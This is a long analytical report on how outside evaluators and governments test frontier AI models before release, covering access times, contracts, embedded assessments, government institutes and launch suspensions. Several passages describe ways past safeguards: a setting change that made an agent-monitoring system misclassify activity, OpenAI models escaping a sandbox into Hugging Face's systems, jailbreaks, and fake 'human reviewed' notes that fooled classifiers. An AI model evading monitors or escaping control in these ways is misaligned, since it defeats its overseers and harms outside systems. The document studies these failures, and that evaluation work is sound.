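Labs don't routinely say how long evaluators had access to a model. miclchen collected the available figures from system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. The table gives the figures for independent organisations.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups, not named | "A number of weeks" |
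| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before launch |
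| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before launch; less time for testing |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, across two checkpoints |

These numbers are less precise than they look. Some measure how long evaluators had access to the model and others how long they worked, and none shows how many people were working. For o3, the lab and the evaluator report different lengths. Many models had outside tests of unknown duration, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

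In April 2025, shortly before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, both for its own staff and for outside groups. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Published figures partly support the report. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, while METR had a week or less with o1-preview and GPT-4.5. But METR then had at least two weeks with o3 and three with GPT-5, so testing periods for outside evaluators have been short but have not steadily shrunk.

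OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for open-ended investigations, where the evaluator first has to work out what to test. For example, Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give Anthropic a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on February 5 and reported Apollo's decision in the system card.

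On the outcome scale, Apollo's refusal counts as disclosure only. Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework both provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", so a missing assessment need not hold up a launch at either company. Readers still learned from the refusal that nobody at Apollo was prepared to vouch for the model on the evidence available, which a hurried report might have hidden.

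Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5, and perhaps Gemini 1.5 Pro, might meet that standard. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly four weeks before launch, but it is unclear whether its access lasted until launch day, and its own work took three weeks.

An evaluator's influence on a release depends less on the length of its access than on the time between a finding and the launch, which labs rarely publish.

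### Confidentiality, approval and pay

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, but they are the best public evidence of what an evaluator accepts in exchange for early access.

The confidentiality clause covers what OpenAI tells the assessor, the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract, and anything an unreleased model produces. An assessor who found something alarming could therefore warn OpenAI, but not the public, while a public warning might still affect the launch.

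Some of this secrecy can outlast the launch. The contract's definition of an unreleased model includes individual snapshots, so an unreleased checkpoint stays confidential even after the finished product is on sale. That could make it hard for an evaluator to show that a lab had shipped a model despite worrying results from an earlier version. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy for most information, but only after two years, and trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

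Assessors need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything from their work. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are ordinary reasons for a review. But the published clause doesn't restrict OpenAI to those reasons, so as written it gives the company a veto. The reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular show that OpenAI has approved the publication of detailed outside work. They don't show whether it has refused any, or whether evaluators soften their drafts because they know OpenAI will review them.

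OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. Payment doesn't depend on the results, so assessors don't earn more for a favourable finding. The wish to be hired again is still an incentive, and it matters more to an organisation with salaries to cover than to a professor who tests a model for a few days.

METR avoids most of that pressure. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, and it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. But even an evaluator that refuses fees needs the lab's permission to see a model before release, and a lab that dislikes a report could invite someone else next time.

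Anthropic's terms for METR changed during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though the reviewers knew throughout that it could. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

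A second METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared two weeks later on different terms. Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing evidence. At the top of the review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

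Readers can now tell a well-supported conclusion from one they have to take on trust. But a company's redactions, even when legitimate, can still remove most of the support for a finding. Outsiders reading METR's conclusion about Anthropic have to rely largely on METR's reputation.

### Two reviews that changed the evidence

The gpt-oss review of 2025 is the clearest published case of evaluators changing how OpenAI prepared a release. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of these models, the numbers that define how they behave. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and OpenAI can't take the copies back, so a review before release mattered more than usual.

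OpenAI staff tried to retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, a danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework, in biology or hacking. They used this method, called adversarial fine-tuning, to find out whether someone with bad intentions could do the same. Few organisations outside the big labs have the computing power and skills for this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to check its methods and results without repeating the experiments.

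The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared records of the model's attempts at the tests and details of how staff had retrained it. The assessors sent back structured recommendations for improving the method and the tests, and pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision. OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process in response. In its research paper and the system card, it recorded which recommendations it adopted, which it declined, and why it declined them.

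AI labs rarely give written reasons for how they handle outside findings. Most invited red teamers never learn what became of theirs, but a gpt-oss assessor could look up OpenAI's response and dispute it publicly. METR also published its own summary of the review in October 2025, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence about it.

The outcome is harder to grade because the assessors improved the test OpenAI used to decide on release, but OpenAI doesn't credit them with changing the models, the release date or who could use them. Their influence falls between disclosure and a new safeguard. If the first version of the test had underestimated what an attacker could do, better fine-tuning in the test could have revealed this and stopped the release. But the assessors couldn't make OpenAI wait for another round, and they saw the experiments only through the records OpenAI gave them.

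METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is weaker evidence of the same kind of influence. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating AI research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It described the differences between the two and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. METR was clearly involved in discussing the revision, but this doesn't establish how much of it METR caused, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

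### Working inside the labs

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it prompts. That tells them little about how the lab uses the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, or whether staff would notice if the model did something it shouldn't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a lab's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually while working in its offices.

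In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator sending prompts from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

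METR tried a broader approach in the same period. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, so METR could look at four companies in a month. The lone evaluator at Anthropic saw far less of the industry, but could find a fault in how one company's systems were set up.

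The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could ask how OpenAI had put together its data and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

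In October, a METR pilot exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Together, these exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find faults the labs have missed. However, they concerned the labs' internal use of AI, and none is known to have changed a public model launch.

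In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside a bank. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor's objections are backed by law.

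Anthropic's first choice of evaluator had commercial ties to the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would red-team its models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding, neither of which existed yet, would be better.

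A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, including not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture does not seem to fully meet that test, since Anthropic pays it and it has a large business built partly on Anthropic's tools. Its findings could still be useful, because it knows how big companies use AI in practice, which METR may not. They would be more credible if another evaluator could check them.

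The October announcement included METR, which is better placed financially. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could publish without an Anthropic veto. SecureBio was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

METR's deeper access soon led to a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Crossing a threshold has consequences under a lab's own policy, but the review came out in November, well after the models it discussed.

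### What embedded evaluators could still lack

Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and give reasons whenever they refuse a request. They also want evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The lab could redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

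METR's November assessment came close to following that last recommendation, but the report was still missing most of its key evidence. So how well the recommendation works depends on how broadly a lab defines "sensitive". An evaluator could publish more by waiting until the information was out of date, but by then the model would probably have been on sale for some time.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the lab's response, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. The lab would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, but only for one review of one release. Escalation would let evaluators' concerns reach people above the managers responsible for a launch, though the board could still go ahead.

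Labs have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. Evaluators working inside a lab may accidentally learn trade secrets, and a court might order them to hand over what they have found. While access is voluntary, a lab that grants it also risks embarrassment that its more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest clear procedures for publication and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. They also mention clauses that would let a lab withdraw before findings are published, which would make volunteering safer but would in effect restore the lab's veto.

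There are also few qualified evaluators, so an organisation that stations staff at one lab may have to take them off tests of new models elsewhere. Embedded work could therefore make the short testing periods before launch even harder to fix. Evaluators who spend months alongside a lab's employees may come to share their assumptions. Rotating staff or using several organisations would help, but would reduce the familiarity that makes embedded work valuable.

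### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a new AI law. By then, METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei also announced several delays, which are easy to confuse:

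- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it improved its misuse classifiers.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

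*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) both described a delay to training, whereas Johnson reported that the six weeks applied to the release of the latest model. Rojas quoted Amodei's reasons for the delay, which were better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. The pause in general release, which CNN covered in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), was a separate decision with a different cause.

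Amodei attributed the release pause to Anthropic's own findings. In the passage Johnson quotes, he wrote of the misuse classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He did not mention an outside evaluator in that explanation. On the outcome scale, the pause is a costly change in timing, but the only evidence for its cause is the lab's own account, so it does not count as documented influence by an outside evaluator.

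Outsiders may still have contributed. Accenture's job included testing safeguards, and SecureBio specialises in one of the dangers that such classifiers are meant to block. METR is less likely to have contributed, because its published reviews that autumn dealt with misaligned models and the automation of AI research, not misuse by customers. METR can now publish without Anthropic's approval, so it could say in a future report what part, if any, it played in the decision. Whether Accenture and SecureBio could do the same depends on their contracts.

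## Government testing by agreement

The British and American governments also test major models before release, by agreement with the labs. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge, such as information about weapons, that METR or Apollo would not normally have. But they depend on the labs for access, as private evaluators do, and neither institute can block a launch.

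### From agreement to report

Testing starts with a memorandum of understanding, in which a lab agrees to share models before and after release. The clearest account of the American procedure is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Labs frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

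CAISI can then tell the lab what it found, but the lab decides what to do about it. NIST hopes the work will lead to "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what AI can do and where international competition stands. So a test can be useful to the government even if the lab doesn't change the model. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many led a lab to change something, and it announced no minimum testing time or requirement that labs respond to the findings.

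### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In late 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a timeline of the American institute, lists this as the first joint US-UK evaluation. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each ran its own tests and compared the results with those of earlier models.

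The hacking results were unremarkable. The model succeeded on 32.5% of attempts at the American challenges and 36% at the British apprentice-level tasks, compared with 35% and 29% for the best comparison model in each set. The safeguards did worse, with publicly available jailbreaks getting past them in most of the American tests. The British testers also found the model vulnerable.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model in October, and published a report in November. Anthropic did not credit them with any change to the launch, so this counts as disclosure only on the outcome scale. Its response may have been reasonable, because it had judged the model not dangerous enough to need its stronger safeguards, and a jailbreak matters less when the model can give little dangerous help. Still, the testers disclosed the weakness to readers themselves, which invited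 red teamers rarely do.

### Flaws that the labs fixed

Better evidence of influence came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that the institutes had found. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A skilled attacker could combine them with a trick that hijacks the agent to take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the product after launch, so the fix did not affect the original release.

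UK AISI concentrated on the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and let them switch some protections off, which makes it easier to find a weak layer that another layer would normally hide. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to policy enforcement and further training for its classifiers.

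Government testers got past Anthropic's early safeguard classifiers by adding false notes that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that one attack.

All of these count as changes to a safeguard, and none involved a delayed or cancelled launch. The companies named the institutes' findings as the cause, and CAISI published its own account of the work, so the evidence is stronger than it is for most individual experts. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and they had reason to please two governments.

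### From the 2024 agreements to CAISI's new name

President Biden's administration set up the American institute, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order in 2023. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department also made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing and asked it to set up voluntary agreements, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows American science and innovation policy. The same small office therefore has to look for faults in companies' models and keep those companies willing to cooperate.

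On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. A government spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI did not explain in the announcement what the updates had changed. Meta was not among the five companies.

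CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly under pressure. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. There is no report that the centre gained the power to block a release. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its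 budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's.

A June 2026 bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) would have established a centre like CAISI in law, under yet another name. Without such a law, the administration can redirect CAISI, and has repeatedly done so.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order created a second route into government testing, in which CAISI has no named part. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency 60 days to design it. The order works as follows:

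1. Agencies build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests that measure how good a model is at advanced hacking.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
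5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they run up to the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. A lab that used the full window would give government testers longer than METR has had with almost any model, and at an earlier stage, when changes are easier to make. But a lab could also offer three days and still follow the order. The order does not require the developer to act on the results or the government to publish them.

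Hacking is the only capability the order covers. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

Companies may face more pressure to join than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalty for staying out, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. Labs want both, so the government has some leverage even without the legal power to make them join.

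Accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement is, including whether labs can choose their own early-access partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the government now had to approve the companies that get early access to the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, and an official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first.

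### Who shaped the order and saw the framework

The administration had spent a year loosening oversight of AI when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* identifies Mythos as the trigger for the change in policy that preceded the order. It also cites public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, as contributing factors.

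Officials then consulted the companies whose models they meant to test. In late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard the early plans at about the same time, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported a proposal for a working group of executives and officials to design the oversight. The cyber director's office also briefed Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

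Industry seems to have got some of what it wanted. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR is a lobbying firm, so it is well placed to know but may also want to show that lobbying works. No named official has said the window was shortened because of industry's objections. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the drafters had to consult.

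The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with industry on August 4, but that the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

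The contents are known only from leaks. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people familiar with the meeting, who said the government would review only closed models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption for open models. The exemption spares developers who may lack the staff for a classified review, but it also leaves out releases that nobody can undo, such as gpt-oss.

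*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when officials previewed the framework. The exemption may partly explain this, since officials had less reason to brief companies they did not plan to review. But a small company with a closed model still needs to know what will happen if its next model crosses the threshold, which its largest competitors already know.

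In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. The groups argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest labs while everyone else worked without knowing what the framework said. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

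### The dispute over British access

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The concern is plausible if a model can find flaws in government software, because each extra group with access adds some risk of a leak.

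A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason: "they're American companies". According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Under the previous president, however, the two institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also gave nationality as the White House's justification.

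Kelly linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. If that is right, UK AISI could no longer influence those launches by the time the public heard of the request.

According to Politico, as cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object. Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after the White House intervened. OpenAI's response is less clear because no report identifies a specific model it withheld, and neither company answered Reuters' questions.

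The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times reported it the next day in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributed the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and said the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. American labs are therefore free to share unreleased models with UK AISI again, but they are not required to. The reports do not establish which models they have shared since.

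The episode is good evidence that a government can change who labs consult without a legal order. The White House's request removed an outside check but did not change the launches, which is the reverse of what the outcome scale measures. UK AISI lost access at another government's request despite having about eight times CAISI's budget. It regained access through diplomacy, whereas a private evaluator would have had no minister to lobby for it.

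### Whose interests the institutes represent

Government institutes are arguably the most accountable to the public of the outsiders who test models before release. Voters cannot remove METR's staff or a chemist invited by OpenAI, but the institutes answer to ministers or presidents who face elections. Legislators can also question the institutes' officials, as Congress did when CAISI stopped publishing.

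But voters have delegated a fairly narrow job. NIST describes CAISI's agreements in terms of national security, and the agencies Trump chose to write the framework deal with finance, intelligence and domestic security. None is responsible for schools, wages or discrimination, so government testing leaves out many of the same concerns as the labs' own thresholds do.

The White House's tighter control of CAISI could make this better or worse. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more support. The request is not purely self-serving, because a better-funded tester would probably find more faults in OpenAI's models, but the company may expect some goodwill in return.

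People outside the United States and Britain have even less say. Many of them use the same models, and an attacker can use a model released in California against a bank in Jakarta. An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since 2024, but membership does not oblige any lab to hand over a model. Even Britain, a close ally of the United States with the better-funded institute of the two, found that its access depended on American consent.

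Some of the benefits extend beyond the United States, as when OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which protected users everywhere. Early access to models is harder to share. Trump's order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of American organisations that might receive powerful models for their own defence. A hospital in Kenya faces similar attackers, but nobody in the process is responsible for representing it.

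### The case for secrecy and the case against

Government testers have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. If they published their test questions, the questions might end up in models' training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with Astra. A detailed account of a successful attack could also help criminals before the lab fixed the flaw.

Secrecy also makes labs more willing to share. A model version without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, said in October that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A lab might reasonably refuse to give such a version to testers who could not protect it, or who planned to publish everything they learned.

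These arguments apply to test questions, attack methods and the models themselves, but they are much weaker for the rules of a review. An attacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, who may take part or whether a lab has to reply to the findings. Developers need this information to plan a release, and outsiders need it to judge whether the review could affect that release. The NSA's exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it.

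*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a paper from a policy research group (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), makes the related objection that the public should not have to accept powerful AI systems on "institutional faith" when it could have verifiable evidence. Because CAISI's reports are now unpublished, people outside government must trust that the tests were sound and that the labs acted on the results.

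In the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes published scores, comparisons with other models and the fact that common jailbreaks worked, but left out instructions for an attack. They could also publish what the lab did about each finding, with a delay for flaws that hadn't been fixed. If they noted any classified evidence they had left out, as METR now does with Anthropic's redactions, readers would at least know how much was missing.

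## Government orders and requests that changed a launch

Testing agreements leave the release decision with the lab, but American officials intervened three times between April and July 2026. They objected when Anthropic wanted to share a powerful hacking model more widely, forced the company to withdraw two models it had just launched, and got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The review framework that Trump's June executive order called for was not ready until August, so officials handled each case as it arose.

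### The objection to wider Mythos access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners under Project Glasswing, its programme for letting defenders use the model first. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that it then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. By the end of the month it wanted to add roughly 70 more organisations, which would bring the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

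The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection, and Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, confirmed it with an administration official on April 29. Officials worried about security, with some reason, since a few unauthorised users had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. That second concern partly reflected the government's own interest as a customer.

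Some weeks after the objection, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The objection may have delayed the expansion or changed who was on the list, but neither side has said it did.

Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more organisations had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off this customer once the government asked. The government thus ended access for only one of more than 150 organisations, and did so without a legal order.

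Much of this story comes from anonymous sources in the Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, which had a part in what happened next.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The main dates come from Anthropic's own accounts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from press interviews with both sides.

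| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive covering both models |
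| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets Mythos 5 return to a list of approved US organisations |
| June 30 | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). American export rules can treat a transfer to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

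People lost access to Fable after building it into their work. Developers' automated jobs froze halfway, and companies rushed to replace the model with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* on Fable's expected return.

### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Just after Fable's launch, Amazon researchers testing the model found a way past some of its safeguards. It identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings first.

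Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was scheduled to speak with White House officials on June 11 about another subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on that call, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report, dated his conversation with officials to June 12. In both accounts, he raised concerns about advanced models in general, not only Anthropic's.

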